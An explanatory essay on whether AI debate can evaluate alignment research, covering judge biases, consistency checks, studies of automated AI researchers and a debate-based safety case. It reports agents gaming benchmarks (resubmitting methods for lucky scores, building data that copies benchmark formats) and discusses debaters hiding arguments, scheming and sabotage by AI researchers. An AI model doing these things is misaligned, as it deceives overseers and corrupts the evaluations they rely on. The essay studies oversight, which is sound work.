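According to Goldman, when one expert believes a claim, a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if the second is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. A disciple who accepts 80% of a guru's opinions, but is no more likely to reject the false ones than the true ones, adds no evidence. Further copies of Alice would be close to disciples, and even models from different companies share many errors. Levy objects that a novice would have to be an expert to tell how independent human experts are. Independence is easier to assess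 in AI systems, because researchers can measure how often two models make the same mistakes, at least on questions with known answers.

A benchmark score is the closest thing a model has to a credential. Goldman says credentials rest on agreement among the people who award them, so they are worth less in a field whose authorities disagree about the main questions. Authorities on alignment strategy disagree in this way, so a benchmark score is worth less as a credential there.

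Evidence of bias can be very informative about people. Goldman mentions research by Friedberg and colleagues, who found that, among published studies of new cancer drugs, 38% of those funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Such evidence helps a novice when only one expert has a conflict of interest, but a bias that affects a whole field is much harder to notice. Two debaters trained by a laboratory that has always favoured A's method might both overrate it, and Bob would then argue against it less well than he could.

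Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. His example is the claim that there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. In 2001 only experts could assess it, but on that day anyone there will be able to check it. A person who repeatedly gets such claims right must know something, and a novice can recognise this without learning any astronomy.

A track record is easier to get for AI systems than for people. A juror can't investigate the records of two rival witnesses, but a laboratory can put the same debaters and judge through thousands of questions with known answers. The resulting record belongs to the whole procedure, so it gives no reason to believe Alice over Bob, but it could show how much weight to give the verdict. However, research projects take years to succeed or fail, and by then the laboratory will have replaced the models. A good record on ordinary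 projects may also be a poor guide to questions about systems that don't exist yet.

Levy doubts that any such list can help someone who doesn't know whom to trust. He accepts that people use these criteria, but thinks they use them only to extend trust from sources they already rely on to new ones, so someone who starts with bad sources will apply the criteria badly. A laboratory that already believes in A's method could easily choose evaluators who also believe in it. Scored forecasts seem less vulnerable to this than the other four sources, since believers and sceptics can both see whether a project met a target they agreed on in advance.

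### What the judge's decisions teach

Beth Barnes, who worked on OpenAI's debate experiments, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that someone who ran a debate only once would have no particular reason to believe the answer, because debate is meant to work through training. The meaning of a verdict on the funding question therefore depends on what judges rewarded in earlier debates.

AI safety researcher Abram Demski argued in 2020 that a judge who simply picks the more plausible side would reward the wrong things. His example was a debate about the sum of a long list, where the debaters are supposed to learn to split the list in half. Early in training, neither debater is reliable, so the judge has no reason to believe a claim about half the list, and a debater gains nothing by making one. Catching the opponent in a lie may not help either, because it doesn't show that the debater's own answer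 is right. Late in training, if one debater always answers first and has learned to give the best answer, the judge will expect the other to be wrong and pay less attention to its objections, so the first debater has little reason to support what it says.

Demski also found faults in stricter rules. If every unrefuted claim counts as true, the debater who speaks last has an unfair advantage. If the first debater to say something false loses, debaters are safest saying very little, since the opponent can attack each supporting claim.

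Paul Christiano replied that the judge should assume any unchallenged statement would survive a challenge in a slightly shorter debate. When no time remains, the judge should go by their best guess. A debater who justifies a claim will then usually beat one who doesn't. Christiano granted that this assumption is false early in training, and said the open research question is basically what a judge can infer when an answer is defensible. Vanessa Kosoy, also a safety researcher, preferred an honest judge and debaters with fixed opposing answers. Demski agreed that fixed answers would greatly reduce his worries about honest judging, but he still doubted that false claims would always be exposed.

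The funding debate has fixed answers, but it has another problem that mathematics doesn't. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the judge must decide only whether Alice's original answer is correct, ignore persuasive language, and count her solution as wrong if it cites an advanced theorem without proving it. These rules make sense for a question with a correct answer that a careful reader can often verify. A judge with similar instructions for the funding debate would have to rely on their own estimate of A's chance. If that estimate stays at 20% after the debate, Bob wins, even if Alice caught him misquoting a report. Over many such debates, the debaters would mostly learn which estimates the judge already holds.

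A laboratory could reward conduct that the judge can check, such as quoting accurately and answering objections. That would probably make the debates more useful to read, but it wouldn't show whether A's chance is above 24%.

### Checks that need no answer key

The laboratory can at least find out whether the verdict depends on things that shouldn't matter.

The simplest check is to ask the judge again. The AI judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* needed 11 runs on average for a majority vote to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 runs. A single run can therefore mislead even when the debate is unchanged.

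Another check is to swap the order. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a small AI judge changed 32% of its verdicts when the two answers it was comparing were swapped. A much stronger judge changed 14.7%. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found that when debaters took turns, the judge significantly favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models. This may be because the second speaker's last argument goes unanswered. Swapping the finished speeches would make such a debate incoherent, so the laboratory would have to run it again with Bob going first. It could also have both debaters write each round at the same time, as Carro and colleagues did in their 2026 experiments.

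The laboratory can swap sides, so that the system that argued for A now argues for B. If the two debaters are different models, this shows whether the verdict depended on the project or on which debater was better. The laboratory can also use a different judge, though two judges may share an error.

Finally, it can lengthen the debate. If three more rounds reverse the verdict, the earlier verdict was a bad prediction of what the judge would think after more argument. Debaters who know which turn is their last can hold back a claim until then, when nobody will have time to refute it. Demski suggested ending debates at random, so that every statement has the same chance of getting a reply.

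A verdict that fails these checks shouldn't decide where the money goes, but passing them is much weaker evidence that a verdict is sound. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that AI judges can score above 0.95 for agreement with themselves and still be severely biased towards answers in one position. For example, a judge that always picked the first answer would agree with itself perfectly.

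Swapping the order would expose that judge, but other biases produce the same verdict after every swap. Suppose the judge in the funding debate gives any unfamiliar method a 20% chance. This judge picks B regardless of who speaks first or which system argues for it. A second judge with the same habit would agree. More rounds would not change the verdict, because Alice has no evidence that could establish the true chance. If A's chance is really 30%, the verdict is wrong every time even though it passes all the checks.

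The judge in the 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues may have had a bias of this kind. On average, 84.5% of its verdicts on a question favoured the same side in simultaneous debates, compared with 77.7% when it heard a single adviser. Debate may have produced more stable verdicts just because it did less to move the judge away from what it already believed, so stability alone doesn't show that debate was the better method.

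Reading the judge's reasons also helps check the verdict. In the weakest pairing that Elasky and colleagues tested, reviewers called 30–75% of the judge's correct rejections "lucky" because the judge hadn't done the work that would justify them. In the grid puzzles, at least 89% of wrong approvals happened because the judge accepted the proposer's rule and reran the proposer's examples without testing the rule on the new grid.

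A laboratory can look for the same failings without knowing which project is better. It can check whether the judge opened the reports on Bob's five projects or only repeated his count, and whether the judge asked why projects with the same method are a better comparison than projects with the same goal. A judge who did both could still have the wrong estimate.

To detect whether the judge underrates unfamiliar methods, the laboratory would need cases with known outcomes. It could have the judge assess old projects without telling it how they turned out. If the judge gave each of a large group of unfamiliar methods a 20% chance of success and 30% of them succeeded, the laboratory could raise the estimate for A accordingly, provided A was similar enough to those projects.

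## Which output should be used when debate evaluates alignment research?

A laboratory can correct for a biased judge only if it has enough past cases with known outcomes. Some alignment research produces such cases every few hours, and some may never produce one, so the best output for a debate depends partly on the kind of research being evaluated.

Carlsmith distinguishes work that raises a score, which he calls "number-go-up", from normal science and conceptual research. He sorts research by how people can check it, so even very abstract work can count as normal science. He includes mathematics because people are good at checking proofs, and relativity because people could test its predictions. Research can also move from one category to another. The 2018 debate proposal was largely conceptual when it appeared, but he thinks it would have counted as empirical if researchers could have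 tested it straight away.

### Ten failures with a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to improve benchmark scores by fixing ten alignment failures in small language models, including deception, invented facts and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks.

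The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. For example, a model that rises from 60% to 70% on a benchmark has closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any one of them shows no improvement, so a method couldn't win by doing very well on one benchmark without improving the others. They also disqualified methods that clearly reduced the model's general abilities.

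For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The researchers also had 28 people who had published on these failures propose methods, with up to eight hours for each idea. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on each. The comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 scored attempts.

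Chen and colleagues ranked the methods by benchmark score and used AI monitors to check the code for rule-breaking. They did not use debate. A judge's opinion about which method worked best would only have been a less reliable estimate of what the benchmarks already measured.

Debate might still help police such a system. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, but in some it had built training data that copied a benchmark's format. A judge can check a narrow claim like whether a dataset copies a benchmark by opening both files and comparing them, so a plain verdict would be a suitable output.

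It is much harder to say what the scores imply about a model in use. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are only proxies for how a model behaves in use, and they didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Two debaters who argued about whether a better deception score makes the next model trustworthy would be going beyond what has been measured.

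### Two papers that the experts rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied work that no single score can capture. They took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and gave each to an AI agent for six days, with $3,000 to spend on model use. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as if for a conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables is given data unlike any it has processed before.

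The agents did nearly all the engineering unaided and ran hundreds of experiments, but the reviewers gave their papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model Chen and colleagues used. So this model could beat experienced researchers' first ideas when it had a score to show what was working, but it did badly when it had to interpret its results. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues saw similar failures when they repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol.

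The paper on tabular data contains a disputed interpretation. The agent tried several ways of using the model's internal signals, found that none worked, and concluded that such signals offer no advantage. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". An AI reviewer that the agent consulted had made much the same objection, that the failure of six statistics doesn't show that every other statistic would fail. But it listed its serious objections alongside many minor ones, and the agents generally responded to such criticism by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

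Kirgis and colleagues did not use debate either. A debate that narrows to one objection might have helped, because the agent would have had to answer Nguyen's point or lose. A judge wouldn't need to know much about tabular data to see that six failures don't establish a general rule.

A verdict on a whole paper is harder to trust. The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, but this doesn't show good judgement because, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, a reviewer that rejected everything would have done the same. Expert verdicts are also an unreliable standard. When two committees at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If each paper had a right answer, one committee was wrong in each disagreement, so the committees were wrong on at least an eighth of the papers on average. A perfect judge scored against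 their decisions would appear wrong at least that often.

For disputes about interpretation, a crux is often more useful than a verdict because researchers can test it with an experiment. During the personas project, the agent tested a rival method with the same training budget, and the result overturned the main claim of the agent's draft. A debate that identified the need for this comparison would have been useful even if the judge could not predict the result.

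### Why conceptual work is harder to evaluate

Conceptual alignment research includes proposals that nobody can test yet, accounts of how future systems might cause harm, and overall strategies. Carlsmith thinks human judgement of such work is somewhat informative, but he notes that experts disagree about which existing alignment research is good. Anyone who wants an AI to do alignment research as well as the top experts has to decide who those experts are.

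People who judge human research also have evidence about how it was produced. They often know that a colleague is honestly trying to do good work. This is harder to know about an AI, which may have learned to produce whatever reviewers like. A debate about a finished paper won't provide much of this evidence, so developers would need to get it elsewhere, such as by studying how the AI behaves on tasks where mistakes are easy to catch.

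Carlsmith also doubts that debate can make up for every lack of expertise. He thinks a giant team of ordinary online workers would be badly placed to evaluate new research in string theory, even if they divided the work into small tasks and listened to AIs debate it. String theorists might be in the same position with superhuman research. But he expects it to be substantially easier to evaluate AI research at the level of the best human experts, which is his first priority.

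Carlsmith's more hopeful argument is that progress on empirical alignment research would help with conceptual research. If AIs could do empirical work as well as the best people, they could run large numbers of experiments on debate and other oversight methods, and invent new ones. They could also study what happens inside models and how behaviour on easily checked tasks carries over to other tasks. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that this would be enough to build AI researchers at the level of human experts, without major theoretical advances that nobody can test. He expects safe superintelligence to need more conceptual work.

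The two studies of automated research support only part of this argument. Chen and colleagues' agents were good at raising scores, but Carlsmith's argument requires agents that can also design and interpret experiments, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed at that. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some.

Even if excellent experiments showed that judges who use debate are right 90% of the time about biology, someone would still have to decide whether that figure applies to a debate about future AI systems. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can directly measure how well a skill carries over to a task whose results they can't evaluate. Experiments could still expose protocols that fail on easier questions, which would be a good reason not to use those protocols on harder ones.

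### What the safety case sketch requires

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues' 2025 sketch of one sets out what would have to be true for a company to rely on an AI researcher trained by debate. Their imagined AI works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, and in about twelve hours it does one or two weeks' worth of human work and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. They continue to train the AI through debates about its work while it is in use.

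The argument depends on three main assumptions:

1. The debaters have not avoided strategies that would win. For example, a model might never use a strong counterargument because it doesn't want humans to learn it, and training cannot reinforce an argument that no debater makes.
2. The protocol stops obfuscated arguments from winning, which is the purpose of prover-estimator debate.
3. The judges' input is good enough to reward correct answers reliably.

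For the third assumption, Buhl and colleagues worry only about systematic errors, because they expect random errors to average out over many training debates. An AI that simulates human judges would do much of the judging, so the people must judge well and the simulation must copy them accurately. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the most difficult parts of the argument. One of their ideas is to let debaters block claims that they think people are likely to be biased about.

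They do not think the argument is strong with current techniques, but they hope to build a similar one for automated alignment research. They think work on debate is worthwhile even if companies plan to leave most alignment research to AIs, partly because it would help people evaluate the AIs' proposals. But they warn that research taste and plans may be hard to defend in a series of deductive steps. If so, debate would often fail to support a good research plan, even with honest debaters.

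A year later, three of the four researchers who wrote the sketch raised a more specific doubt in a paper with Bowkis. Developers who want to know whether the next AI is scheming have to combine many uncertain findings into one probability. In a standard debate, the steps of an argument together prove its conclusion, so the protocol has no good way to combine findings whose errors are related.

For example, ten papers might each suggest that a system is safe, each with a 20% chance of being mistaken. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are mistaken is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is false and makes them all mistaken, the chance is at least 10%. Developers could hold a sensible debate about each paper and still underestimate the overall risk by a factor of a million. Bowkis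 and colleagues conclude that existing oversight protocols are not suitable for these overall assessments.

### Four outputs for 100 claims

A debate about a research claim could end in a forced verdict, a decision made only if the debaters agree, a verdict the judge may withhold, or a report of the crux with a probability.

In an invented example, AI agents produce 100 research claims, 50 of them sound, and a laboratory wants to build on the sound ones. A judge who must rule on every claim correctly classifies 70% of the sound claims and 70% of the unsound ones. The table shows what the laboratory would accept under each rule, using figures explained below.

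| Output | Sound claims accepted | Unsound claims accepted | Claims left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced verdict, 70% accurate | 35 | 15 | 0 |
| Decision only on agreement, 85% accurate | 25.5 | 4.5 | 40 |
| Decision only on agreement, 70% accurate | 21 | 9 | 40 |
| Verdict only when the judge is confident | 17 | 3 | 60 |
| Crux and probability, followed by 30 experiments | 35 | 3 | 30 |

With forced verdicts, the laboratory accepts 15 unsound claims, so three in ten of the claims it builds on are wrong.

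Now suppose the laboratory acts only when the debaters agree, which they do on 60 claims, half of them sound. If 85% of those decisions are right, the laboratory accepts 4.5 unsound claims on average and leaves 40 claims undecided. It loses little by leaving them undecided if the judge's forced verdicts on the 60 agreed claims were also 85% accurate. In that case, 51 of the judge's 70 correct verdicts were on the agreed claims and only 19 were on the other 40, which is slightly worse than tossing a coin.

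If agreement carries no information, accuracy stays at 70% and the laboratory accepts nine unsound claims. That is fewer than 15 only because it decided fewer claims. Three in ten of the accepted claims are still unsound, and deciding 60 claims chosen at random would have worked just as well. A comparison of these rules therefore needs both the number and the share of accepted claims that are unsound.

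Real debaters may leave few claims undecided. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment with exam questions, debaters agreed 98% of the time and were right in 62–65% of those cases. At the same rates, the laboratory would decide 98 of its 100 claims and accept 17 to 19 unsound ones, more than it would with forced verdicts.

A judge who can withhold a verdict doesn't depend on the debaters to signal doubt. The 70% average could come from 40 claims that the judge assesses with 85% accuracy and 60 with 60% accuracy, with half of each group sound. If the judge decides only the first 40, the laboratory accepts 17 sound claims and 3 unsound ones. This works only if the judge can tell the two groups apart. Human judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment were more accurate when they felt confident, but they were also overconfident.

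The debate could instead report a probability and a crux for each claim. The laboratory would then see that the judge gives 30 of the doubtful claims a 60% chance of being sound, and it would know what might settle each one. If it runs a conclusive experiment on each of the 30, it finds the 18 that are sound. It then has 35 sound claims, as many as forced verdicts gave it, and 3 unsound ones, a fifth as many.

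That result requires accurate probabilities, debates that find the real crux, and experiments that can settle it. Research like the personas project may often meet the last condition, but conceptual research usually won't, and the laboratory would then have to leave those 30 claims at 60%.

Reliable probabilities also let the laboratory set its threshold for accepting a claim according to the harm and benefit of building on it. If building on an unsound claim does nine times as much harm as building on a sound one does good, the laboratory should accept only claims with more than a 90% chance of being sound. Before any experiments, no claim in the example reaches that threshold, but a laboratory that saw only the forced verdicts would accept 50 of them.

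How often accepted claims are wrong also depends on the share of claims that are sound. Agents can write papers with little effort, and most of those papers may be bad. If only 10 of the 100 claims were sound, a judge with the same 70% accuracy would accept 7 sound claims and 27 unsound ones, so about four in five accepted claims would be wrong.

Buhl and colleagues propose a stricter rule for the finished papers from their datacentre. Developers would train a version of the model to check papers, have it debate each paper several times, and use the paper only if it came out true every time. With five independent debates, each 70% accurate, an unsound paper's chance of passing would be 0.24%, compared with 30% for a single debate, but a sound paper's chance would also fall, from 70% to 17%. If a shared bias gave all five debates the same result, an unsound paper would still have a 30% chance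 of passing.

### Training rewards and single decisions

A 70% accurate judge is more useful in training than in the example above, because training mainly requires a signal about which of two attempts is better. A model might write two papers on the same question, one worth 2 out of 6 and the other worth 1. A conference should reject both, but the model can still learn from a judge who prefers the better one. If the judge does so 70% of the time and errs at random, training gradually favours better work.

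If the judge makes a systematic error, such as reliably preferring papers that cover a weak result with caveats, the model learns to write more of those papers, and additional debates only strengthen the habit. Withholding doubtful verdicts would prevent some of this, but debaters might then learn to make a debate confusing whenever they were about to lose. Rewarding debaters for agreement would be riskier, since they could learn to agree on anything the judge can't check.

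Buhl and colleagues also rely on averages after training. They limit their argument to low-stakes settings, where a small number of mistakes cannot do serious harm. If an AI takes 1,000 actions in a run and 0.1% of them are bad, it takes about one bad action per run. If it needed 20 bad actions in a run to sabotage a research project, it would almost never succeed, provided its mistakes didn't come in clusters. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that the AI uses each remaining mistake to do as much damage as it can.

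The decision to deploy a much more capable AI is a single action, and one mistake could be catastrophic, however low the average error rate. Buhl and colleagues say that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't be in a low-stakes setting, so their argument would not cover those systems.

A ranking is not enough for such a decision, because the better of two safety plans may still be unsafe. As in the funding example, a bare verdict would also not show how close the decision was, so a crux and a probability, with the reasons for that probability, would be more useful to the people responsible. They would also need to decide before the debate what happens if nobody can settle the crux. For example, if the crux is whether a test for scheming would work on the new system, the company could commit to keeping the system out of use until someone finds out.
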